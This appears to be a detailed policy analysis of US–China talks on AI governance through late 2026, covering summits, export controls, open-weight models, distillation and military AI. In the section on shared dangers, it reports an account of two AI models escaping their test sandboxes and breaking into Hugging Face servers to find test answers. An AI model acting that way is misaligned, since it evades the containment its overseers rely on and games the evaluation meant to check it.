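| First AI dialogue, September 2026 | No shared text | China: the dialogue took place under the trade talks | Nothing made public |
| Washington, September 2026 | They will hold another exchange in or by November and set up an incident channel | US: both will call AI "super intelligence" | Hold the exchange and set up the channel |
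| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No shared text | Xi: AI must stay under human control. Trump and Bessent, speaking to reporters: joint guardrails, and humans involved in military decisions | Nothing in writing |

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement without giving a purpose for the talks. The US readout said they were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that the Chinese statement was vaguer, and listed AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects on which the two governments should cooperate.

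The Americans had hoped for more from the meeting. Newspapers had reported beforehand that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of drones and the control of nuclear warheads, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The presidents made no such pledge. Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

Lawfare offers several reasons for this. The two countries had rarely discussed military AI. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so it had nothing new to give in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. China was also not the only cautious country, since the United States had dropped a similar nuclear clause from its Political Declaration on military AI that year because the clause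 was deterring other countries.

China accepted a promise on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima just a year later, although the United States was still a rival and still had nothing new to offer, so those two obstacles probably weren't decisive. The wording may have mattered more. The New York Times described the American aim in 2023 as barring AI from nuclear command and control, which includes many sensors, computers and communications systems. The Lima promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

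### Geneva, May 2024

Officials held the promised talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

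The American officials had come to discuss AI, but the Chinese officials' job was to manage relations with the United States. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to the one it took in earlier climate talks with the United States, which were partly about climate and partly about giving the two countries something to cooperate on. Diplomats managing a relationship can count the meeting itself as a success, but officials trying to reduce a risk can't.

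In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say this mismatch caused the talks to drift into politics and trade. They describe the Americans as technical experts and the Chinese as political and foreign policy officials. That overstates the difference. The US readout lists China's science ministry, its industry ministry and its internet regulator among the participants, so China did bring technical agencies, but it didn't put them in charge. The American delegation also included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips, so the Chinese delegates could raise any complaints about chips with the agency responsible.

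Accounts of the agenda also differ. The official American account describes the subject as AI risk and safety, and mentions sustainable development and misuse. The Chinese account covered technological risks, global governance and ways to support economic and social progress, according to a summary by Chinese state radio in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military applications of AI, but the official accounts don't support this. Asia Financial later reported that the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. Someone may have raised weapons in private, but there is little public evidence that they were the focus.

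Each government also used its readout to accuse the other. The Americans had raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese had protested against US "restrictions and pressure", as PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported. According to a later news report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told its reporter that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

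That is an American's view of Chinese motives, but the suspicion would be reasonable. The United States was asking China to discuss restraint while restricting the chips that China needed to catch up. American officials could answer that they had imposed the controls partly because of how China's armed forces might use AI, and that they could hardly lift the controls in exchange for talks.

The officials issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects. They never met in that format again, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, called the results of the bilateral talks "modest".

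### Lima, November 2024

In a single sentence on nuclear weapons, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The sentence is in a paragraph about AI but doesn't mention AI itself. The presidents recognised a need, but neither committed to do anything by a set date or to show the other how he controls his own weapons.

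People often describe the promise as broader than it is. *Fears of an AI breakthrough*, for example, calls it an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would include early-warning software.

The next sentence in the readout calls for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI in general. Any military could describe its own work that way, so the sentence doesn't rule anything out.

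It's unclear who prepared the nuclear promise. The Geneva talks don't seem to have covered the subject, and at Woodside it had been left to Sullivan and Wang, so their private conversations are the likelier source. If so, two officials who reported directly to their presidents reached an agreement within a year on a subject that the agencies at Geneva apparently hadn't taken up. That would support negotiating narrow promises at the highest level, at least when neither military has to change anything.

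Xi criticised American export controls at the same meeting, KIOS reported, but still agreed to the promise. A grievance about chips therefore doesn't have to block an agreement on a use of AI that neither side much wants.

### Beijing, May 2026

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest for more than a year. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that an announcement by Anthropic on April 7, 2026, changed the administration's mind. The company's new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic would not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

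Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). About a week after the visit, the United States had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

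Trump told Fox News that AI guardrails had come up in the talks, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while competing. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most capable models from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Such a protocol would protect both governments from these groups without restraining either government. In its announcement, China instead talked about improving AI governance for the whole international community.

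Each side also explained the talks in a way that flattered itself. By July, Chinese state media and commentators were claiming that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump said in September that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. If a government sees an offer to talk as a sign of weakness, it has a reason to wait for a better offer.

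### The Treasury takes over

US and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September 2026, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. They met in New York on September 20 and in Washington on September 23, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China's Commerce Ministry announced the dialogue and said follow-up work would continue under the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry didn't say what, if anything, the two sides had agreed about AI.

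This arrangement fixes the most obvious fault of the Geneva talks. Both leaders are senior economic officials who are close to their presidents. They also meet regularly because of recurring deadlines in a trade truce. In July there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top committee, which could have produced another mismatch.

But neither Bessent nor He controls any weapons, and the US Treasury doesn't specialise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, warned that political authority helps only if both sides also bring people who understand AI, cyberattacks and intelligence. The two countries seem to be handling military crises through a separate channel. In September, China's Foreign Ministry announced that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between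 their armed forces, according to CBS News. An accident with an autonomous weapon could fall under either channel, so the two governments should decide in advance which one would handle it.

Placing the AI dialogue under trade also puts it alongside tariffs, soybeans and chips, so an official who wants a better deal on any of those can threaten to cancel the next AI session. The dialogue would probably also stop if the trade truce, which runs until January 10, 2027, broke down. Even so, holding regular meetings under trade is better than having none, as was the case after Geneva.

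### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met at the White House the day after Bessent and He finished their talks. Their governments' written accounts match on two points: the countries would hold another exchange on the risks and benefits of AI, and they would set up the incident channel. The United States promised the exchange "by November 2026" in its fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China listed both plans among eight points of consensus, according to Mint.

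Neither point limits what either country may do with AI. Even the channel was only an outline. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would call for a warning or what a warning would contain.

Trump seemed content with that. Before the meeting, he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, and afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said that a country in the lead doesn't open its AI to others.

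Chinese officials also had reservations. At a Foreign Ministry briefing on September 28, a journalist suggested that the new arrangement, with its narrow focus on safety and warnings, mostly reflected American thinking, while China had always wanted something broader. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, didn't dispute this, and answered that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to the Hong Kong news service ET Net.

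### "Super intelligence"

The American fact sheet calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake, and wants all US government documents to use "super intelligence" instead. The administration uses the term to mean AI in general, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

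The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and Chinese statements still refer to artificial intelligence.

The difference is harmless in a press release but could cause trouble in an agreement. If the American text forbids "SI" from launching an attack, a later US government could argue that it covers only superintelligent systems and not the simple software that steers a drone. Chinese officials would have signed a text about all AI. Drafters can avoid the problem by leaving out both names and describing the function they want to prohibit, such as selecting a target.

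### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue in a speech on November 10, nine days before the presidents met. The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also create the direct channel for serious incidents. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance this work but didn't mention whether the channel was operating yet.

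It is unclear whether the exchange promised by November took place. The Korea Times had thought the promise probably referred to the presidents' own meeting. If so, the presidents kept it, since AI came up there. But neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Trump's and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a session of the dialogue.

The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's Commerce Ministry announced this within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The same ministry had announced the AI dialogue in September but apparently announced no second one, which suggests, but does not prove, that officials never held a separate session.

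China's written account, published by Xinhua, separates what the two sides agreed from what Xi said. It reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but it presents keeping AI under human control only as a request by Xi. It therefore records no agreement on AI, although American officials claimed two in spoken remarks.

Trump's version was "joint guardrails", which NPR noted was a change of direction for a president who had opposed limits. Bessent described an agreement on military decisions. In the same interview, he gave a third version, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. This version may be the clearest, but it is certainly the weakest, because a general could meet it by ordering an offensive and then releasing a thousand drones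 that choose their own targets.

### Four views of what the talks should seek

American specialists disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander presented their own view alongside those of three others.

The most limited proposal is for American and Chinese officials to regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing a few technical risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would not negotiate, and they would keep export controls, open-weight models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

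Bessent's speech shows that the US government now wants roughly this, so it is the easiest of the four to get. But its record is poor, since the Geneva meeting was an exchange of views on managing risk and led to no second session. Better experts might help, as MacCarthy and Schonander argue. But useful exchanges on testing would sometimes require officials to reveal what their best models can do, and Trump has said that the United States won't open up its AI. Some test methods are also dangerous to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains a fair amount of information about how to do it.

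Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "parallel" discussions and actions. Each country would take safety measures because it thinks they are sensible, without waiting for the other or asking for anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt this idea and cite the promise made in Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as an example. In their view, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the promise, but each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control.

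The Lima promise, the only written one the talks have produced, is good evidence for Sheehan's approach. But parallel action works only where a country would hold back even if its rival didn't. Each country would probably refuse to let software launch nuclear weapons whatever the other did, but limits on drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link would require each side to hold back in return for the other doing so. Sheehan's approach rules out that kind of bargain.

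Triolo thinks the dialogue could set up a mechanism for managing crises, in which the governments define red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats, autonomous military escalation, theft of models, and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that this was too much to hope for in the next phase.

Each was partly right. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel, which is the kind of thing a crisis mechanism needs, but they have published no red lines. Red lines on cyberattacks look especially hard to agree, since Trump said after the Beijing summit, "what they do, we do too", as quoted by CSIS. Triolo expected little from the first meeting, and told Reuters that officials might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model (one of the most advanced), according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly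 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The two governments have not published a definition. They could start a crisis mechanism without one, but each would have to know which systems any red lines cover.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the most from the talks, including agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but leave those controls out of the safety talks.

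This approach has the least support in the record. No meeting has constrained either country's AI capabilities, and the combination is close to what Sullivan thinks Chinese officials fear. According to Global Times, Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, described American aims in similar terms after Shenzhen, saying that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Chinese officials may see a limit on both sides as a way to preserve the American lead.

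But McGuire is right that somebody eventually has to negotiate. Exchanges of good practice and parallel promises can't stop the uses of AI that most need an agreement, which are those that give one side an advantage. The presidents are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could publish Bessent's sentence about major military operations as a joint text in English and Chinese. This would be a small step, because the sentence is so loose that neither army would have to give up a weapon. If either government refused even that, constraints on what their AI can do would be a long way off.

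## Getting both governments to accept a limit: rivalry, chips and unequal capabilities

A government will keep to a limit on its AI only if it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A simple game shows what that expectation depends on. The United States and China each choose either to forgo a dangerous use of AI or to build a system for it. The American score comes first in each cell.

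| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country does best by building alone, so each has a reason to sign an agreement and then cheat.

Suppose the other country catches a cheat with probability p and then starts building too, which leaves the cheat with 1 point instead of 4. Cheating then brings 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, points on average. Holding back brings 3, so cheating has no advantage once p reaches one third. If building alone is worth 5 points, the average is 5 − 4p, and p has to reach one half. A more useful weapon therefore requires better inspections. If spies would catch only one cheat in ten, cheating with the 4-point weapon would bring 3.7 points on average, and neither country could count on the other to hold back.

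Building alone might also be worth only 2, because the system endangers the country that owns it. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as the other does, even without inspections. AI control of nuclear launch is probably like this, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could affirm human control in one sentence in Lima, while nobody has agreed limits on drones. A country that expects its rival to build still gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back, so fear alone could lead both to build. That fear is weak for launch decisions, because a government gains little by copying a rival's software that might start a nuclear war by mistake.

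The game also assumes the two countries are equals. Suppose the United States expects to win an open race and values it at 3.5 instead of 1. It would then prefer the race to an agreement worth 3. Better inspections wouldn't help, because the penalty for cheating is a race it expects to win. Nobody can measure these scores, but much of what the two governments argue about amounts to a disagreement over them.

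### The American lead

Trump said in July 2026 that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win", according to Asia Times. In the May interview where he called guardrails hard to combine with competition, he also said the United States was ahead by a lot and would win if it was smart, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs. A president who believes both is close to the 3.5 case.

Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University's analysis *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He also wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials could easily take that as an invitation to adopt American rules.

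The Fudan researchers think the lead is smaller than Bessent suggested. They cite Stanford University's finding that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by having people vote between anonymous answers. Arena probably understates the difference, because voters may not notice which model is better at a week of difficult programming. The researchers also report that private investment in AI is about 23 times as high in the United States as in China. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that the leading Chinese models were only months behind.

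If the United States leads China by only a few months, it can't be confident of winning, and an agreement looks better than it would with a lead of several years. Policies that widen the lead therefore give Washington less reason to sign one.

American companies have encouraged the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI sells to AI developers and the Pentagon, so it gains from such a race. That doesn't make Wang wrong, but officials should be careful about treating the industry's estimate of the danger as independent advice.

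Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the usual reply to the fear of falling behind, arguing that safety rules have too little effect on the race to matter and might even help. This is persuasive for tests before release and for a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover a serious cap on training, which would slow the leader down by design.

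### China's fear of being frozen in second place

Many Chinese commentators think the United States wants rules to stay ahead. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted in July that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no concessions on chips. Asia Times reported that Chen accused Washington of seeking rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. A Global Times commentary from the same week claimed that Washington no longer expects to eliminate China as a competitor and is trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

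These are opinions in the press, and Global Times is more combative than most Chinese diplomats, but official language is similar. In July, China's Commerce Ministry called American threats to sanction Chinese AI companies typical "AI hegemony", according to Cumhuriyet's *Çin'den ABD'ye yapay zeka şirketlerine yaptırım tehdidini durdurma çağrısı*.

Whether the fear is justified depends on how the limit is designed. If the largest American training run used 10 units of compute and the largest Chinese one used 3, an agreement could freeze both countries at their current levels. China would have good reason to refuse, because the freeze would keep it in second place, much as the naval ratio of 1922 kept Japan behind the United States. The agreement could instead set a common ceiling of 10, but the United States would have good reason to refuse that, since China could catch up while it stood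 still.

Banning a particular use of AI mostly avoids this problem. A rule that software may not order a nuclear launch restricts both countries equally, however many chips each has. The country that is ahead may still give up more if its military software is better, but the rule doesn't stop the other from catching up in everything else.

Some Chinese experts object to slowing down AI development on any terms. Gao Wen, who sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is the main thing" and that worries shouldn't lead to restrictions that hold AI back, according to the Russian news site SIA. Gao would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design or change their own goals. Trump has also rejected calls to slow down, so a training cap would face opposition from influential people in both countries.

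### Chips

The United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has also kept the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. These export controls make it slower and more expensive for China to build the strongest models, whatever agreements it signs.

American policy on slightly older chips has been less consistent. The Fudan researchers, citing Reuters, write that around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Commerce Department approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. Trump first said chips hadn't come up at the summit, then said they had and that "something could happen". Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

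Nvidia had delivered none of these chips by late May, and Trump said China had chosen not to buy them. The Fudan researchers put more of the blame on the American conditions. The rules require sellers to pay the US government a share of the revenue and to send the chips through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and hidden backdoors. The researchers write that Beijing could also see accepting these terms as recognising Washington's authority over China's chip supply. Both explanations are probably true. Chinese companies made more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and Beijing wants that share to rise.

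On November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new rule covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that would give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need licences for advanced chips. Trump often takes such steps before meetings with Beijing, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

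The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of this rule, so Bessent can hardly tell his Chinese counterpart in the AI talks that another department is responsible for chips.

One proposal is for the United States to offer China chips in exchange for restraint. The United States has few other things that China wants as much, and Trump has already let relations with China influence chip export controls. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

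But the trade would be difficult. The United States can't take back chips it has delivered if China breaks its promise a year later. Congress could also undo the American half of the bargain, since one Senate bill would let it review licences for advanced chips. MacCarthy and Schonander reject offering better chips in return for limits on Chinese open models. The offer will also be worth less as China's own chips improve.

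MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping chips out of the talks, but that isn't entirely up to the United States either. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. Still, the chip controls didn't prevent the promise in Lima, and three days after the November rule Xi asked Trump to work with China on AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

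### Open-weight models

Almost all of China's leading models are open-weight. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this as a way to build Chinese models into technology at home and abroad, and think China would see any pressure to stop releasing them as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. According to Quartz (2026), Xi made open AI part of his diplomacy at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he also promised training programmes for developing countries.

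This strategy conflicts with Bessent's stated aim for the talks, to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. A criminal can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it where no company can monitor its use. Chinese developers answer that defenders can also inspect, adapt and use these models to protect their own systems, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes. They have a point about cyberattacks, because defenders can repair software. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps someone make a new biological virus, because there is no similarly quick way to protect people.

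The United States is badly placed to ask China to give up open models. Its own AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them and said they had "geostrategic value". The US government has since considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Such limits would make a request for Chinese restraint look even more like an attempt to protect American business.

China may limit its best models for its own reasons. Quartz reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to them. If they impose these curbs, both governments will accept that some models are too powerful to give to everyone. An agreement could then require companies in both countries to run the same tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing its weights, and leave the vast majority of open models alone. This would still be a capability limit, and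 the two governments would have to agree on what counts as failing the test.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

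American officials object to what they call covert collection on an industrial scale. In July 2026, Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, and of switching between ways of reaching Fable to avoid detection (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency made similar accusations against six Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

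In response, China's Foreign Ministry has credited the country's progress to self-reliance. A spokesperson, Mao Ning, repeated this in September and said she had not read the American reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*. The Commerce Ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

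Chinese officials were more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have also asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. The two governments might be able to agree on a modest deal against fake accounts and hidden access without either having to condemn distillation itself.

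The two sides disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Supporters of export controls have reason to prefer the American explanation, because it suggests that China couldn't have kept up without copying, and companies that want to avoid sanctions have reason to prefer the Chinese one.

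If the American official is right, Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, because they advance mainly by copying American models. Distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, according to the Reuters review. This undermines the popular argument that the United States can't slow down because China would overtake it. American officials can't easily claim both that China depends on American models and that it would advance quickly without them.

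### Access to American models

China can't use the strongest American models even for defence. By July, the group with defensive access to Mythos had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, its more heavily safeguarded version. Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models from all users. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government later lifted the restrictions on Fable but limited the more capable Mythos to approved American users. They think offering Mythos to China is politically impossible.

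American caution is understandable, because spies could use the same models that banks use to find security weaknesses. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should help control a danger when the United States shares the main defence against it only with its friends. In July 2026, China gave the UN a position paper that opposes "technological monopolies" and calls for a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models, according to Global Times (2026).

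A shared testing standard would partly address both concerns, because each country could test its own models without handing them over. The two governments could also tell each other about serious flaws in widely used software without revealing the model that found them. The main difficulty is that intelligence agencies in both countries like to save such flaws to use in their own attacks.

### Military demand

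A Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents found that researchers connected to China's armed forces have used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). The researchers want small, specialised models that can run locally without a large data centre (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026). Turning a research paper into a working weapon takes much more work, so the review is better evidence of what Chinese officers want than of what they have.

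American demand for fully autonomous weapons is at least as clear as China's, since the Pentagon refused to rule them out in its dealings with Anthropic.

Being the only side to build systems like these is probably worth 4 or 5 points in the game. Small models that run locally also make cheating hard to catch. Fear of accidents may persuade both armies to keep people involved in some decisions, but it is unlikely to make either give up a useful weapon without verification.

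On autonomous weapons, the Chinese position is in one respect more favourable to new rules than the American one. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, Qing Yuan (2026) argues that existing international law suits these weapons poorly and leaves gaps in responsibility for war crimes. The United States says that existing law is sufficient. But Qing Yuan calls only for "long-term dialogue" on autonomous weapons, so the essay doesn't show that China would accept a ban that constrained it.

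### Who should write the rules

On November 19, 2026, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that had to be managed carefully, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

The Trump administration prefers to work with partners it chooses. Four days earlier, the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, India and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes the declaration as part of Pax Silica, an American-led group that does not include China.

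China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its July position paper says that every country has the right to choose its own path in AI, and that nobody should force countries to take sides. Qing Yuan argues on behalf of poorer countries, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. But China is also a competitor, and it has formed its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July.

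The disagreement over the UN's role matters less than it seems for a ban between two countries, because their presidents can promise to keep AI out of launch decisions without settling it. Both governments also dislike outside supervision. Trump rejects global regulation, and Qing Yuan insists that no one should impose a single regulatory model on sovereign countries. The essay also concedes that the UN has struggled to coordinate AI governance.

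If the United States and China agreed to limit the strongest models, other countries would want a say in who may build them. China has promised poorer countries equal access for years, so it could find it awkward to agree privately with the United States that they should do without certain models.

### Dangers that both governments fear

The easiest place to start is keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, which both governments say they want to do. The Fudan researchers call this a shared national security interest, citing attacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. They also observe that Bessent's focus on such groups made the subject acceptable to both sides by moving the talks away from direct military competition.

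Qing Yuan gives a concrete example of this fear, claiming that criminals used AI in automated attacks on the water and power systems of several cities in 2026. Qing Yuan also complains that flaws in open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries that year, and that incompatible national rules on reporting the flaws delayed the response. American officials could raise many of the same concerns.

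The same essay contains a stronger sign of shared interest. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people didn't intend and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website included this passage in an extract it published on November 27, so the editors apparently still considered it fit to publish.

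The same website had published a similar warning in July. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) described an accident at OpenAI during a security test. Two of the company's models had escaped from their isolated environments, reached the internet and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan compared them to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers, and called for guardrails on advanced models and clear limits on what AI agents may decide.

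Building the most dangerous systems alone is worth less to China's leaders, perhaps 2 points instead of 4, only if they believe this about China's own laboratories. Zhong Yan blamed the accident on an American approach that leaves AI to the market and gives too little attention to safety. A government that thinks only its rival is careless may criticize the rival, but it has no reason to slow its own work. American officials who trust their own companies and worry about Chinese ones make the same mistake.

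The essay's proposals also do little to address the danger it warns about. Qing Yuan blames export controls and exclusive "small circles" for the loss of trust that has blocked cooperation on military AI, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Those projects are worthwhile, but scientists from both countries could track typhoons together for ten years without learning anything about each other's drones. If the danger is as serious as Qing Yuan writes, it makes little sense to start with subjects so far removed from military AI.

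Gao Wen, the adviser who opposes slowing AI down, may offer a better opening. Gao makes an exception for systems that might change their own goals, which is close to the red line on self-improvement that Chinese and Western scientists drew in Beijing in 2024. American officials could ask what Gao would do with such a system and who would decide whether a model qualifies.

### Where the obstacles come from

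A rough way to sort these obstacles is to ask whether a change of policy in one capital would remove them.

| Obstacle | Main origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wants to stay ahead, and the follower fears a freeze | Any rivalry | The United States and the Soviet Union had the same quarrel over nuclear weapons in 1946 |
| Both armies want AI | Any rivalry | Neither can safely give up a useful weapon alone |
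| Chip export controls | Washington | The United States imposed them and could relax them, but two presidents of different parties have kept them |
| No Chinese access to the strongest American models | Washington | The US government decides, along with the company |
| Opposition to global rules | Washington | The Biden administration was willing to sign multilateral texts |
| Covert distillation | Beijing, if the accusations are right | Chinese authorities could stop it, but the two sides dispute its extent |
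| Reluctance to limit open-weight models | Mostly Beijing | China's industry relies on them more, though Washington also promotes them |
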